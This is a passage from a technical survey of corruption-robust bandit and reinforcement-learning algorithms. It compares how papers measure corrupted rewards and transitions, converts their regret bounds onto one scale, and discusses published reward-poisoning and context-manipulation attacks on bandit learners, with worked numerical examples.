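Only the summed difference grows with the number of altered steps. Wei and colleagues count every change as if it occurred at all H steps. The two papers led by Ye limit corruption separately at each step, so an attacker with a limit of ζ can introduce ζ of corruption at every step, or Hζ in total.

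The last row uses rewards of at most 1/H per step. After the first step, at most 0.9 of the episode's reward remains, so a distance of 0.01 can change the value by at most 0.009. For the attack on all ten steps, the limit is 0.01 × (0.9 + 0.8 + … + 0.1 + 0) = 0.045. This limit is less than half of c_t because the supremum allows V to reach 1 even when little reward is left. A change to the transition after the last step counts in full toward c_t, although it can't affect the value.

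The summed amounts can be converted to the same scale as c_t. In the units of Chen and colleagues, assuming that each step's reward is at most 1, an episode's value changes by at most

reward amount + (H/2) · transition amount.

The ½ turns absolute differences into total variation, and H is the most reward that can be lost by moving to a wrong next state. Dividing by H gives a limit of 0.01 for the one-step attack and 0.1 for the ten-step attack. A paper that adds the reward and transition amounts directly leaves them on different scales, so the missing H must appear in its regret bound.

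If we count corrupted episodes, the possible damage also depends on the episode length H. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, the learner can lose up to H in total reward in one corrupted episode, and so up to CH in C of them. Zhang and colleagues don't use a fixed H. They multiply a reward k steps in the future by γᵏ, where γ is below 1. These weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), which replaces H and equals 10 for γ = 0.9.

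### Where each measure misleads

The next table gives the size of six changes in one episode with H = 10. The attacker changes transitions at only one step and rewards at every step. The learner visits the altered pairs except where stated.

| Change | Count | Summed difference | Bellman times H | Visited Bellman, per step | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.99, 0.01) becomes (0.98, 0.02) | 1 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 |
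| (0.5, 0.5) becomes (0.49, 0.51) | 1 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| (0.8, 0.2) becomes (0.2, 0.8), next states of equal value | 1 | 1.2 | 6 | 0.6 | 3 |
| The same swap at a pair the learner never visits | 1 | 1.2 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) becomes (0.999, 0.001) | 1 | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.001 | not allowed |
| Every reward falls by half its range | 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.05 | not covered |

The swap in the third row does not harm a policy that earns the same reward from either next state. In general, a change in transitions alters a policy's value by at most TV times the gap between the next states' highest and lowest values. The swap of 0.75 and 0.25 in the opening section reaches this limit. None of the transition measures take the next states' values into account. Wei and colleagues note that c_t can be strictly larger than the largest change in any policy's value.

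The measure ignores the values of states because a measure based on the true optimal values would miss changes that distort the learner's estimates during learning. Two states may be equally good under the best policy but not under the policy that the learner currently follows, and the learner doesn't know either set of values in advance.

In the fourth row, c_t is 6 even though the learner never sees the altered transition, because the supremum is over all pairs. An attack confined to one state can therefore exhaust any budget. Schlisselberg and colleagues give the example of a communication network with one vulnerable router. Suppose the attacker can send a packet anywhere from that router in each of 10,000 episodes. The summed difference can then reach 2 per episode and c_t can reach 10, so their totals can reach 20,000 and 100,000. The scaled regret over 10,000 episodes cannot exceed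 10,000, so a regret bound that contains either total is vacuous.

Counting only visited pairs gives a smaller total if the learner seldom uses the router. If the learner uses it in 1% of episodes, the total is at most about 100. As with a rarely played action in a bandit, a small total does not prove that the attack is harmless, since the learner may be avoiding a good route because of the false transitions. If every packet has to pass through the router, the total can again reach 10,000.

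Schlisselberg and colleagues therefore count the steps in an episode at which the transitions may change arbitrarily, and call this number Λ. At all other steps, the kernel must be the same in every episode. If the transitions change only at a router that every packet reaches at the same step, then Λ = 1, however large or frequent the changes are. The measure is useful only for small Λ, because the regret bound grows exponentially with Λ. It also excludes an attacker who makes tiny changes at every step, a case the summed and Bellman measures handle easily.

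## How to compare regret bounds for corrupted Markov decision processes

The bound √T + C can mean different things in two papers on corrupted MDPs, because T, C and regret may be defined differently. T may count episodes or single steps. The rewards of an episode may add up to at most 1 or at most H. Regret may be measured in the true MDP or in the corrupted ones. The definition of C can even change between versions of the same paper. In *On Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Corruptions and applications to block MDP*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2021) count corrupted time steps. In the published version, *On Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Corruption and Its Application to Block MDP*, C is the number of corrupted episodes, each of which can contain up to H corrupted steps.

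| Paper | Time counted in | Largest total reward per episode | What the corruption level adds up | Regret computed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues | steps | H | corrupted episodes | true MDP |
| Chen and colleagues | episodes | H | summed changes, rewards and transitions apart | true MDP |
| Wu and colleagues | episodes | 1 | corrupted steps | true MDP |
| Wei and colleagues | episodes | 1 | Bellman differences times H | true MDP |
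| Jin and colleagues | episodes | H | summed changes in transitions | altered MDPs |

Dividing regret by H converts a bound for rewards that add up to H into one for rewards that add up to 1. If T counts steps, it must be replaced by H times the number of episodes. Several of these papers give the remaining dependence on H only as an unspecified polynomial, so a difference of about a factor of H between two bounds shouldn't decide a comparison.

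### A hundred small changes or one altered episode

Suppose H = 10 and an attacker makes the breakdown change from the previous section at all ten steps of 100 episodes. If C counts corrupted episodes, it is 100. Wei and colleagues' Bellman measure is 0.1 per episode, so their C is 10. If the attacker instead alters everything in a single episode, the count is 1, while their C can reach H + 1 = 11, or 2H = 20 by the looser limit they state. The summed transition change also reaches 20. The first attack is therefore a hundred times larger than the second by the count, but about the same size by the Bellman measure.

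Each altered episode adds at most H + 1 to Wei and colleagues' magnitude C, so their bound of √T + C implies a bound of √T + (H + 1)N when an attacker alters N episodes. A bound in terms of N does not generally imply one in terms of C, because an attacker can spread a tiny total corruption over every episode. The exception, as in the previous section, is an attacker who acts after seeing the true next state. Zhang and colleagues' count is then about 10 here, close to the magnitude.

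The next table gives the values of three bounds for a million episodes with H = 10, leaving out logarithms and factors of S (the number of states), A (the number of actions) and H. The formulas are (1 + C)√T + C² for Lykouris and colleagues, √T + (1 + Cᵖ)(Cᵖ + Cʳ) for Chen and colleagues, and √T + C for Wei and colleagues. A bound is "vacuous" if it is at least 1,000,000.

| Attack | Episodes altered | Cᵖ and Cʳ | Bellman total | Lykouris and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Wei and colleagues |
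|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakdown change in 100 episodes | 100 | 20 and 0 | 10 | 111,000 | 1,420 | 1,010 |
| Everything altered in one episode | 1 | 20 and 10 | 11 | 2,001 | 1,630 | 1,011 |
| Everything altered in 1,000 episodes | 1,000 | 20,000 and 10,000 | 11,000 | vacuous | vacuous | 12,000 |
| All rewards off by a tenth of their range in 10,000 episodes | 10,000 | 0 and 10,000 | 1,000 | vacuous | 11,000 | 2,000 |

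### Small state spaces

With the factors restored, the 2019 bound of Lykouris and colleagues is

(1 + C)·(√(SAT) + SA(C + S)),

times a polynomial in H. Their learner runs several copies of an algorithm, each built to tolerate more corruption than the one before. It can use a copy that tolerates C corrupted episodes only about once in C episodes, like the slow copy of Fast-Slow GP-UCB, so that copy takes about C times as long to collect its data. The delay multiplies the clean regret.

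Elimination methods gave regret bounds with additive corruption terms for bandits, but the methods don't carry over easily to Markov decision processes. Lykouris and colleagues show that plain action elimination has regret exponential in the horizon H. For example, if a learner must make ten correct choices between two actions to reach the informative state, choosing at random gets it there in one episode out of 1,024 on average.

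Chen and colleagues treat each policy as an arm. With S = 20, A = 5 and H = 10, there are 5²⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴⁰, policies. Because one episode gives information about many policies, the number of episodes needed to estimate them all at once grows only with the natural logarithm of that number, about 322. The computation is still infeasible, and Chen and colleagues call their exploration routine inefficient. If the attacker corrupts transitions heavily, the routine doesn't finish on schedule, and the learner repeats that stretch of exploration. These repetitions appear to produce the factor 1 + Cᵖ in the bound.

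Wei and colleagues obtain an additive C without knowing its value, with the same parallel copies and guesses that they use for linear bandits. Each copy is a version of UCBVI, a standard algorithm that adds an exploration bonus to the estimated values. Its regret is

√(SAT) + S²A + SA·C,

again times a polynomial in H.

Wu and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for a known C, in which the term SA·C comes from their algorithm's bonus. If C observations are false, the estimate for a state-action pair with n visits can be off by about C/n. The bonus therefore includes min{2C/|n − C|, 1}, which stays at 1 for the first 3C visits and then shrinks roughly like 2C/n. Its sum over all visits to one pair is of order C, up to a logarithm, so the sum over all SA pairs is of order SA·C. With S = 20, A = 5 and a million episodes, the clean terms come to 12,000, and 100 corrupted steps add 10,000.

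If the attacker sees the learner's action first, no algorithm can avoid this term. For one state and A actions, Wu and colleagues prove a lower bound of order CA by essentially the same argument as the earlier bound of order dC for perpendicular actions. Zhang's lecture slides *On Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Corruptions and Applications to Block MDP* (2021) give the corresponding MDP lower bound, which is of order CSA for K ≥ 2CSA. If the learner can reach any of S states through a short tree of choices, each state-action pair acts like one arm.

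Wei and colleagues' bound matches this lower bound in its dependence on C, but the two results assume different attackers. Wei and colleagues' attacker must choose the corruption based only on past episodes. For K unrelated arms, such an attacker adds regret of order C∞ rather than KC∞, so the factor SA may be avoidable in their setting.

The difference between the attackers matters even more when C is unknown. Wu and colleagues show that if a learner guarantees regret of at most √K + K^α·C^β for every C and K without knowing C, then α + β/2 ≥ 1. This rules out an additive C term (α = 0, β = 1) when the attacker sees the action. Wei and colleagues can achieve that term because their attacker commits before seeing the action. Terms of C² and C√K meet the condition with equality. For an attacker who sees the action, Chen and colleagues prove a bound of √T + (Cᵖ + Cʳ)², and by the theorem an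 additive term cannot have a smaller power of the total corruption.

All three upper bounds become smaller when the best policy is clearly better than the rest. Wei and colleagues replace √T with 1/Δ when 1/Δ is smaller, where Δ is the gap between the best and second-best policies. Lykouris and colleagues use a finer quantity G, which is never larger than 1/Δ, but they multiply it by 1 + C. Wei and colleagues left open whether one bound can combine G with an additive C. Jin and colleagues later proved a bound with an additive corruption term and a gap quantity no larger than the one in Wei and colleagues' bound, but their learner must know the total amount of transition corruption.

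### Linear MDPs and larger function classes

In a linear MDP, each state-action pair has a vector of d known features, and the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in these features. The number of states can then be infinite. Least-squares value iteration works backwards from the last step. At each step it fits a linear function of the features to the observed reward plus the estimated value of the next state.

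An attack changes the average of this target by (𝒯_tV − 𝒯V)(s, a), where V is the estimated value function for the next step. Each step of the episode is therefore a corrupted linear contextual bandit in which the visited states determine the available feature vectors. As in that bandit problem, regression leads to a squared total. For a version of LSVI-UCB, the standard algorithm of this kind, Wei and colleagues give a regret of

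√(d³T) + d·√(T·Σ_t c_t²),

times a polynomial in H.

The squared total can be large here because a single episode can have a c_t well above 1. Over a million episodes, one wholly altered episode with c_t = 11 gives a squared total of 11,000, while a hundred episodes with c_t = 0.1 give 1,000. The usual shorthand √(CT) gives only 3,317 for the single altered episode, because the inequality behind it holds only if no c_t exceeds 1. In an MDP, √(CT) needs an extra factor of up to √(H + 1).

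Even so, the resulting bound of √((1 + C)T) is much better than Lykouris and colleagues' earlier bound for linear MDPs, which contains C²√T. Zhang and colleagues note that the earlier bound is vacuous once C reaches the order of T^(1/4), or about 32 for a million episodes.

Wei and colleagues also reach √T + C for linear MDPs, but their algorithm is impractical. They adapt the clipping method behind Robust VOFUL, which limits how much each observation can count in any one direction of the feature space. Its inventors originally designed it to obtain bounds that shrink when the noise is low. For more general function classes, Wei and colleagues prove only √((1 + C)T) and leave the additive bound open.

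Uncertainty weighting, which He and colleagues introduced for linear contextual bandits, gives an additive term for nonlinear functions too. In the 2022 algorithm of Ye, Xiong and colleagues, the uncertainty about a state-action pair z is

sup_f |f̂(z) − f(z)| / √(λ + Σ_i w_i·(f̂(z_i) − f(z_i))²),

where f̂ is the fitted function, f runs over the other candidates and w_i are the weights of past observations. The ratio is large if some candidate fits the past about as well as f̂ but disagrees with it at z. For linear functions it is essentially the uncertainty u_t from the bandit problem.

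Ye and colleagues extended the method in 2024 to learners that estimate the transition probabilities themselves. With M candidate models, the regret is of order

H·log B·√(T·D·log M) + H·D·C.

B bounds the ratio between the probabilities that a candidate model and the true model assign to the same outcome. D is the eluder dimension, the length of the longest list of state-action pairs in which, for each pair, two models can nearly agree on all the earlier pairs and still differ on that one. For linear MDPs, the paper proves that corruption can force regret of order HdC. The factor H appears because C bounds the corruption at each step separately.

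The density ratio can make this bound look much worse than a bound in another measure. Suppose the attacker makes the breakdown change at all ten steps of 1,000 episodes, and the learner meets the altered transition every time. The density-ratio total is 1,000 per step, so HdC is 100,000 for d = 10. The visited Bellman total for the same attack is 10 per step, for which the same formula would give 1,000. If the attacker instead shifted a fifty-fifty transition by the same 0.01, the density-ratio total would be 20 per step and HdC would be 2,000.

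Zhang and colleagues' results need a different conversion because they describe the quality of a learned policy instead of regret. If the attacker alters a fraction ε of the episodes, no algorithm can guarantee a policy closer than order ε to the best one. Natural policy gradient gets within order √ε if the false rewards are bounded. A version that filters out suspicious data gets within order ε^(1/4) even if the false rewards are unbounded.

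If a learner used such a policy in all T episodes, then with C = εT these gaps would add up to regrets of order C, √(CT) and C^(1/4)·T^(3/4). For ε = 1% and a million episodes, these are 10,000, 100,000 and about 316,000, leaving out factors that depend on episode length. The conversion ignores the regret during learning, so it doesn't contradict Wu and colleagues' limit for an unknown C. But it shows that these guarantees remain informative when the attacker alters a constant fraction of episodes, whereas the 2019 bounds become vacuous.

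### Why transitions need their own total

If an attacker changes only the rewards, the learner can still have sublinear regret on the altered rewards, even when the attacker changes them in every episode and by any amount within their range. *Closing the Horizon Gap in Policy Optimization for Adversarial MDPs* (2026) lists HS√(AT) as the rate achieved for unknown transitions and H√(SAT) as the lower bound. With S = 20 states, A = 5 actions, horizon H = 10 and T = 1 million episodes, the achieved rate is about 447,000 and the lower bound is 100,000, while the largest possible regret is 10 million.

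The situation changes if the attacker can also choose the transitions freely. *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (2020) proves that every algorithm then has regret of at least order

min{√(2^H·K), K}

on some sequence of K episodes, with only about H states and a constant number of actions. For a million episodes, the formula gives 32,000 when H = 10 and a million when H = 20.

An example shows how this can happen without any change to the rewards. At every step there are two states, one on a hidden path and one off it. One of the two actions keeps the learner on the path, and the other takes it off for good. The action that stays on the path at a given step is the same in every episode. But the attacker randomly chooses in each episode which state lies on the path, so the learner learns nothing from the states it sees. After the last step, the learner receives a reward of 1 with probability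 ½, or slightly more if it is still on the path. It can only compare whole sequences of actions by their final rewards, as in a bandit with 2^H unrelated arms. Yet the best fixed policy simply plays the action that stays on the path at each step, in both states.

Jin and colleagues measure the corruption of transitions separately from the corruption of rewards. Their regret bound is of order √T + Cᴾ, where Cᴾ covers only transitions, however much the attacker changes the rewards. In the hidden-path example, Cᴾ is of order HT, so the bound is necessarily vacuous.

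Switching from the altered MDPs to the true one changes this regret by at most the order of Cᴾ + Cᴸ, where Cᴸ is the total change in losses, which Jin and colleagues use in place of rewards. Their result therefore implies a bound of order √T + Cᴾ + Cᴸ on the true MDP, the same form as Wei and colleagues' bound. Wei and colleagues' bound does not imply theirs, because when an attacker changes every reward but no transition, it is of order T under both definitions of regret, while Jin and colleagues' bound on the altered MDPs is of order √T.

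The algorithm estimates the loss in a state s by dividing observed losses by u_t(s), an upper bound on the probability of visiting s. Corrupted transitions can distort this estimate by up to about C_t/u_t(s), where C_t is the part of the total corruption Cᴾ that occurs in episode t. A bonus of this size would offset the distortion, but the algorithm is given only Cᴾ, not each C_t. It therefore sets the bonuses as if corruption occurred at the maximum rate of 2H per episode until it reached Cᴾ. For each range of u_t(s) between two successive powers of 2, it adds a bonus of 4H/u_t(s) in the first Cᴾ/(2H) episodes where u_t(s) falls in that range, and none after that. With H = 10 and Cᴾ = 200, the bonus for each range is 40/u_t(s) in ten episodes. These bonuses sum to about 400/u_t(s), compared with a possible distortion of about 200/u_t(s). An outer procedure that tries different guesses for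 Cᴾ removes the need to know it in advance.

Recent work on corrupted rewards has mostly refined the bounds for fixed transitions. Li, Tsuchiya and Yamanishi (2026), in *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions*, prove a bound of order U + √(UC) on the altered losses, where C is the summed change in losses and U grows only with log² T. The same algorithm has regret of order √T if the losses are arbitrary. The square root of C depends on measuring regret on altered losses, as it does in linear bandits. For a learner that observes only the losses it incurs,

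U = H²S⁴A·log² T/Δ_min,

where Δ_min is the smallest gap between the best action and another action in any state. With S = 20, A = 5, H = 10 and Δ_min = 0.1, U is about 1.5 × 10¹¹ at a million episodes, far above the largest possible regret of 10 million. The √T guarantee is the relevant one at this scale.

*Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) studies a learner that follows one long trajectory and updates its value estimates after each step. The learner's error is that of ordinary Q-learning plus a term proportional to the fraction of corrupted rewards, and the paper proves that such a term is unavoidable. It leaves corrupted transitions to future work.

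When transitions can change freely, sublinear regret requires an easier benchmark or a restriction on where the changes occur. *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses an easier benchmark. An unseen opponent influences rewards and transitions, and the learner competes with a benchmark based on the value of the game when both sides play optimally, instead of with the best fixed policy in hindsight. The regret bound is H^(3/2)·S·√(AK), which does not grow exponentially with H. For H = 20, S = 20, A = 5 and a million episodes, this is about 4 million out of a possible 20 million, whereas regret against the best fixed policy can be linear in K over that many episodes.

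Schlisselberg and colleagues restrict the attacker to Λ steps of each episode. If these steps are consecutive and the learner knows which they are, the regret is of order H√(K(SA)^(Λ+1)), even compared with policies that remember the whole episode. For S = 20, A = 5, H = 10 and a million episodes, the formula gives a regret of 1 million out of a possible 10 million when Λ = 1. When Λ = 2, it gives 10 million, so the bound is vacuous. If the learner doesn't know which steps are vulnerable, their regret bound grows as K^(2/3).

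### Corrupted data sets

An offline learner receives a fixed data set, so the corruption total runs over the state-action pairs recorded in it. The damage a given total can do depends on coverage, meaning how well the data represent every direction in which the candidate models could differ. For T recorded trajectories, Ye and colleagues show that corruption worsens the learned policy by at most order HC/(T·Cov), where Cov is a coverage coefficient, and that order C/(T·Cov) is unavoidable. If the data are spread evenly over d = 10 perpendicular directions, Cov is about 1/10. With H = 10, T = 10,000 and C = 10, the upper bound is then 0.1, for values between 0 and 1. If one direction appears in only 1% of the data, Cov falls to about 0.01 and the bound rises to about 1, which is vacuous. An online learner could collect more data in the neglected direction. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022),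 in *Corruption-robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, count altered records instead and prove that changing a fraction ε of them can force a loss of order dε in a linear MDP, even if the attacker changes only rewards. This agrees with C/(T·Cov) when C/T = ε and Cov = 1/d. For general function classes, *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2023) applies uncertainty weighting to the recorded data.

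## How to choose a measure that fits the attacker

Most robust learners need an upper bound on the corruption level before they start, so the choice of measure depends on which total the defender can bound, given what the attacker can do.

### Four questions about the attacker

1. What can the attacker touch? For false rewards, the candidates are C, C∞ and C_sq. Changes to transitions need one of the measures for Markov decision processes. An attacker may also alter the context or the action, which reward totals cover only in special cases.
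2. What does the attacker see before paying for a change? If it sees the chosen action first, its budget limits only C. If it has to commit before the draw, its budget also limits C∞, and the regret bound can have the smaller factor √d when the action set is fixed and the learner randomizes.
3. What does each change cost? To lower the average of ten rewards by 0.5, an attacker can lower one reward by 5 or all ten by 0.5. The changes sum to 5 either way. The first attack alters one record and the second alters ten, but the square root of the sum of squares is 5 for the first and 1.58 for the second. A price per record favours a few large changes, and a price based on squares favours many small ones.
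4. Does the damage come in a burst or all the time? C_sq is much larger than C for a burst and equal to C for a constant error.

The limit also has to hold whatever the learner does, so a small total from one past run is not enough.

| Case | Actions affected | Commits before the draw? | Limit to set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bots that load a page to harm one advertisement | one | yes | C∞, or C if the action set changes |
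| Deleted clicks in a log | one | no | C |
| Sensor or logging outage | all | yes | C∞, or C if the action set changes |
| Model slightly wrong everywhere | all | yes | C_sq, or C_ms if only the worst error is known |
| Flipped preference labels | the pair compared | often not | number of flips |
| A few hostile episodes | all | either | number of episodes |
| Small changes to a simulator in every episode | all | yes | Bellman differences times H |

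### Click fraud and fake ratings

Suppose a platform chooses one advertisement from a fixed set on each of a million visits, with d = 16 and click rates of at most 0.05, so regret cannot exceed 50,000. The clean term in the regret bound, d√T, is 16,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

A competitor's bots load the page 1,000 times and never click the advertisement they want to harm. Each visit lowers that advertisement's expected reward by at most 0.05, so C is at most 50. The competitor sends each bot before knowing which advertisement will appear, so C∞ is also at most 50. The corruption term is 200 with √d·C∞ and 800 with dC, so C∞ is the better choice for a learner that randomizes. If each visitor has a different set of advertisements, the √d factor is not available and the platform has to use dC.

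An employee who can delete clicks from the log is a different kind of attacker. Deleting 100 clicks gives C = 100 and is enough to hide every click in about 2,000 displays of the advertisement. An employee who couldn't see which advertisement the learner displayed would have to plan the deletion for every round, and C∞ could reach 50,000. The term dC is 1,600, while √d·C∞ is too large to give a useful bound.

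Bots that promote an advertisement cause more corruption per visit than bots that withhold clicks. A false click raises an expected reward of 0.05 by 0.95, which is 19 times the effect of a missing click. A platform that can limit bots to 1,000 visits but doesn't know whether they add or withhold clicks has to allow for a C of nearly 1,000.

Fake ratings work the same way. If honest users give an item four stars out of five on average, a false one-star rating changes the reward by 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 200 such ratings give C = 150. This assumes that accounts can rate only the items the learner showed them. If they can rate anything, the data contain actions that the learner did not choose, which the bandit bounds do not cover. The platform can avoid this by ignoring ratings of items that the learner did not show to the account.

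### Faults and slightly wrong models

A logging fault that records no clicks for 5,000 visits affects every advertisement equally. On the same platform, C and C∞ are at most 250, and C_sq is at most about 3,536. At these bounds, dC is 4,000, √d·C∞ is 1,000 and √d·C_sq is 14,142. C∞ is the natural choice because its corruption term is the smallest.

A permanent fault is harder to handle. If the log never records clicks on video advertisements, a learner soon stops showing them, so C for that run is small. But no budget limits the fault, so it continues however often the learner shows them. If a video advertisement is the best one, the learner never finds out, and its regret grows in proportion to T.

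If the model is slightly wrong, the developer can estimate its error from data. Repeating the same action gives an estimate of the noise variance, and subtracting this from the mean squared prediction error on new data gives the model's mean squared error. If the noise variance is 0.0100 and the mean squared prediction error is 0.0104, the model's root mean square error is √0.0004 = 0.02, so C_sq is about 0.02T. With d = 16, √d·C_sq is 0.08T, or 0.08 per round. The estimate holds only if the new data contain the kinds of actions the learner will choose.

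### Flipped preference labels

In dueling bandits, the learner shows two items and observes only which one a person prefers. Di and Gu mention dueling bandits among the problems to which researchers have extended uncertainty weighting.

If the label is 1 when the first item wins and 0 otherwise, each flip changes the label by 1. The number of flips therefore equals the sum of the changes to the labels, so a limit of n flips also limits C to n. For n flips in T comparisons, the squared total computed from the labels is √(nT).

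The count is the same for careless and hostile flips, although hostile flips can do much more damage. Suppose people prefer item A to item B in 60% of 10,000 comparisons. If careless labellers flip a random tenth of the labels, A still wins 58%, because the flips towards A partly cancel the flips towards B. The average label moves by 0.02, so the sum of |ε_t| is only 200 for about 1,000 flips. If an attacker instead flips 1,000 labels that favoured A, A wins 50% and the labels no longer show a preference.

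If each label flips at random with probability q, A's lead shrinks to 1 − 2q times its original size, so A stays ahead as long as q is below ½. A limit on the number of flips is a safe choice when the cause of the flips is unknown, but it overstates the corruption from random mistakes.

### What the attack studies measured

*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) studies an attacker who sees the arm the learner chose and its reward, then changes the reward. The attacker wants the learner to play a poor target arm almost all the time. The paper measures the attacker's effort as the sum of the absolute changes, which is the chosen-action total.

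If the attacker knows the expected rewards, it can lower the reward to just below the target arm's whenever the learner plays another arm. The target then looks best, and a good learner soon stops playing the others. For example, suppose the target has an expected reward of 0.4, a better arm has 0.6, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The attacker subtracts 0.3 from the better arm's reward each time the learner plays it. UCB, the standard algorithm that plays the arm with the highest plausible reward, then plays the better arm about 124 times in a million rounds if it uses Jun and colleagues' exploration bonus. The attacker changes the rewards by a total of about 37 and causes a regret of about 200,000.

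Raising the target's reward would be far more expensive, because the attacker would have to pay in almost every round.

Jun and colleagues show that an attacker who doesn't know the expected rewards can estimate them during the run, and that the total corruption still grows only about logarithmically in T. In a simulation with two arms, their attack made ε-greedy, which explores at random with a small probability, play the worse arm in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds, compared with 6 without the attack. UCB under attack played the worse arm in all but two of ten million rounds, compared with 156 without it.

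A rough calculation shows how two plays of the better arm can be enough. If the gap and the standard deviation of the noise are both 0.1, UCB's bonus for an arm with two plays is about 0.85 after ten million rounds. The attacker can leave the first reward alone and lower the second by about 1.9, which keeps the arm's average plus its bonus below the target's. Clipping rewards to the range from −0.3 to 0.4 would rule out a change that large. The attacker would then need about 18 changes of 0.4, or roughly 7 in total, so clipping increases the total change needed but does not prevent the attack.

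*Near Optimal Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (2020) gives a lower bound on the cost of attacking UCB and an attack that matches this bound up to log log T factors.

*Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Shroff, 2019) gives an attack that does not require knowing which algorithm the learner uses. The attacker estimates how much better each arm is than the target, adds a margin for error, and subtracts the result from that arm's reward. For any learner with regret of order log T over T rounds, the paper states that the total change to the rewards is also of order log T. In its simulations with 100,000 rounds, the total change against UCB was much larger with this attack than with the one Jun and colleagues designed for UCB.

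*Adversarial Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits* (Garcelon, Tarbouriech and colleagues, 2020) points out that the margin in this kind of attack shrinks as the attacker learns. The altered rewards therefore drift over time, and a learner's guarantee for fixed expected rewards may not apply to them. The paper's attack avoids this drift by replacing the reward of every non-target arm with fresh noise that averages zero.

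For linear contextual bandits with rewards between 0 and 1, this attack provably steers any learner with sublinear regret, using an amount of corruption that is also sublinear in the number of rounds T. The paper's abstract describes this amount as logarithmic, but the explicit bound for LinUCB grows as (log T)².

Garcelon and colleagues tested reward attacks on four algorithms, with 40 random problems of a million rounds each. On synthetic data, the algorithms played the target arm in more than 97.8% of rounds on average. On MovieLens and Jester, two datasets of user ratings, the average was above 94% and the worst case was 77%.

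### Why a worst-action guarantee does not cover these attacks

In the example with expected rewards of 0.4 and 0.6, the attacker subtracts 0.3 from the better arm's reward whenever the learner plays it. Written as a corruption function, this rule lowers the better arm's reward in all million rounds. C is 37, but C∞ is 300,000, more than the largest possible regret of 200,000. Every bound that grows at least as fast as C∞ is therefore vacuous.

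An attacker who can predict the actions of a deterministic learner such as UCB can reduce C∞ to C. The learners with good C∞ guarantees randomize their actions, which prevents this.

A guarantee in terms of C covers the attack. For K arms, T rounds and a known budget, the bound of Wang and colleagues is of order √(KT) + KC. With two arms, a million rounds and C = 37, that is about 1,500.

Liu and Shroff say their result shows that no good bandit algorithm is immune to such attacks. Their theorem covers learners with logarithmic regret and an attacker without a fixed budget. If the budget is fixed and the learner knows it, the learner can outlast the attacker, as in the earlier two-world example, but its clean regret is higher.

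Liu and Shroff also study an attacker who changes a stored batch of rewards before the learner's next update. They measure the attack by the square root of the sum of squared changes, which is C_sq divided by √T. For batches of 1,000 rounds and five arms, this measure was below 10% of the same norm of the original rewards for ε-greedy, below 2% for UCB and below 5% for Thompson sampling. All 1,000 trials succeeded, but success meant only that the learner would very probably choose the target arm in the next round.

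These percentages can be converted to C_sq. If the root mean square of the original rewards is 0.8, a change of 2% means C_sq = 0.02 × 1,000 × 0.8 = 16, so C is at most 16. Under this measure, the smallest successful attack shifts all rewards from the same arm by the same amount. If the measure counted changed records instead, the attacker would concentrate the changes in a few records.

### When the attacker changes the context or the action

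Garcelon and colleagues also consider an attacker who changes the description of the user that the learner sees, but the reward still depends on the real user. When LinUCB is about to choose an item outside a target set, the attacker multiplies the user's feature vector by a factor α, so that the reward looks small for such a large vector.

When the target set contained 30% of the items, the attack raised the share of rounds in which LinUCB chose a target item from 28.9% to 98.6% on synthetic data and from 31.1% to 99.6% on MovieLens. For Thompson sampling, the share rose only from 27.2% to 30.9% on synthetic data but reached 98.8% on MovieLens. The theory covers LinUCB but not randomized algorithms such as Thompson sampling, because the attacker has to predict the learner's choice.

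That study measures the attack by the length of the change to the feature vector, not by a reward total. For this attack, one can be converted to the other. If the attacker scales an item's vector by α = 4 and the item's true reward is 0.6, the linear model assigns the displayed vector a reward of 2.4, so the observation is off by 1.8. Scaling does not change which item is best, so a regret bound for the displayed vectors also limits the true regret. If the attacker instead made one user look like another, the best item could change, and no reward total would limit the damage.

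An attacker can also change which contexts the learner sees. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (Qin and Zhang, 2026) lists shifts in the context distribution separately from reward corruption in its framework for contextual bandits.

Finally, an attacker may replace the learner's action, as in *Efficient Action Poisoning Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits* (2021). If the learner chooses an item worth 0.8 and the attacker substitutes one worth 0.3, the observation is off by 0.5, which C can include. The user also loses 0.5 by receiving the worse item. A regret bound for the items the learner chose omits this loss, so it has to be added separately.

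### What an attack on an environment costs

In a Markov decision process, the measure of corruption has to cover changes to both rewards and transitions. Zhang and colleagues count corrupted episodes, so each one counts once, however many changes the attacker makes within it.

The Bellman measure instead adds together the sizes of the corruptions, and a wrong next state can add H times as much as a false reward. An attacker with a limited Bellman total therefore has a reason to prefer false rewards, but one limited by the number of corrupted episodes does not.

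The right measure for a simulator depends on how someone tampers with it. If a user can upload 200 false episodes, the number of corrupted episodes is 200, and the defender doesn't need to estimate the changes inside them. If someone slightly alters the simulator's friction setting, every episode is corrupted, so the defender needs to measure the size of the changes. If only one step can be tampered with, the number of vulnerable steps is the better measure.

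The defender also has to know whether the attacker changes the environment or only the record of it. Zhang and colleagues mention stickers that make autonomous vehicles misread traffic signs. The sign's meaning doesn't change, but the vehicle acts on a false state. One false state in a log can corrupt two recorded transitions, because it is the outcome of one step and the starting point of the next.

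### Models that are worse on bad actions

Developers often have good data on the actions people normally take and little on the rest. This can produce the kind of model discussed earlier, whose error on each action is at most ρ times that action's gap. The errors on the chosen actions therefore add up to at most ρ times the regret.

Liu and colleagues give a general method for using a corruption-robust algorithm on such a model without knowing ρ. Suppose the algorithm guarantees regret of at most A√T + B·C when it knows a limit on C. The method works if ρ is at most ½ and at most 1/(4B). Setting the limit to A√T/B makes the guarantee 2A√T. While the corruption stays within the limit, it is at most ρ · 2A√T, which is at most half the limit. The corruption therefore never reaches the limit if the guarantee holds at every round and not just at the end.

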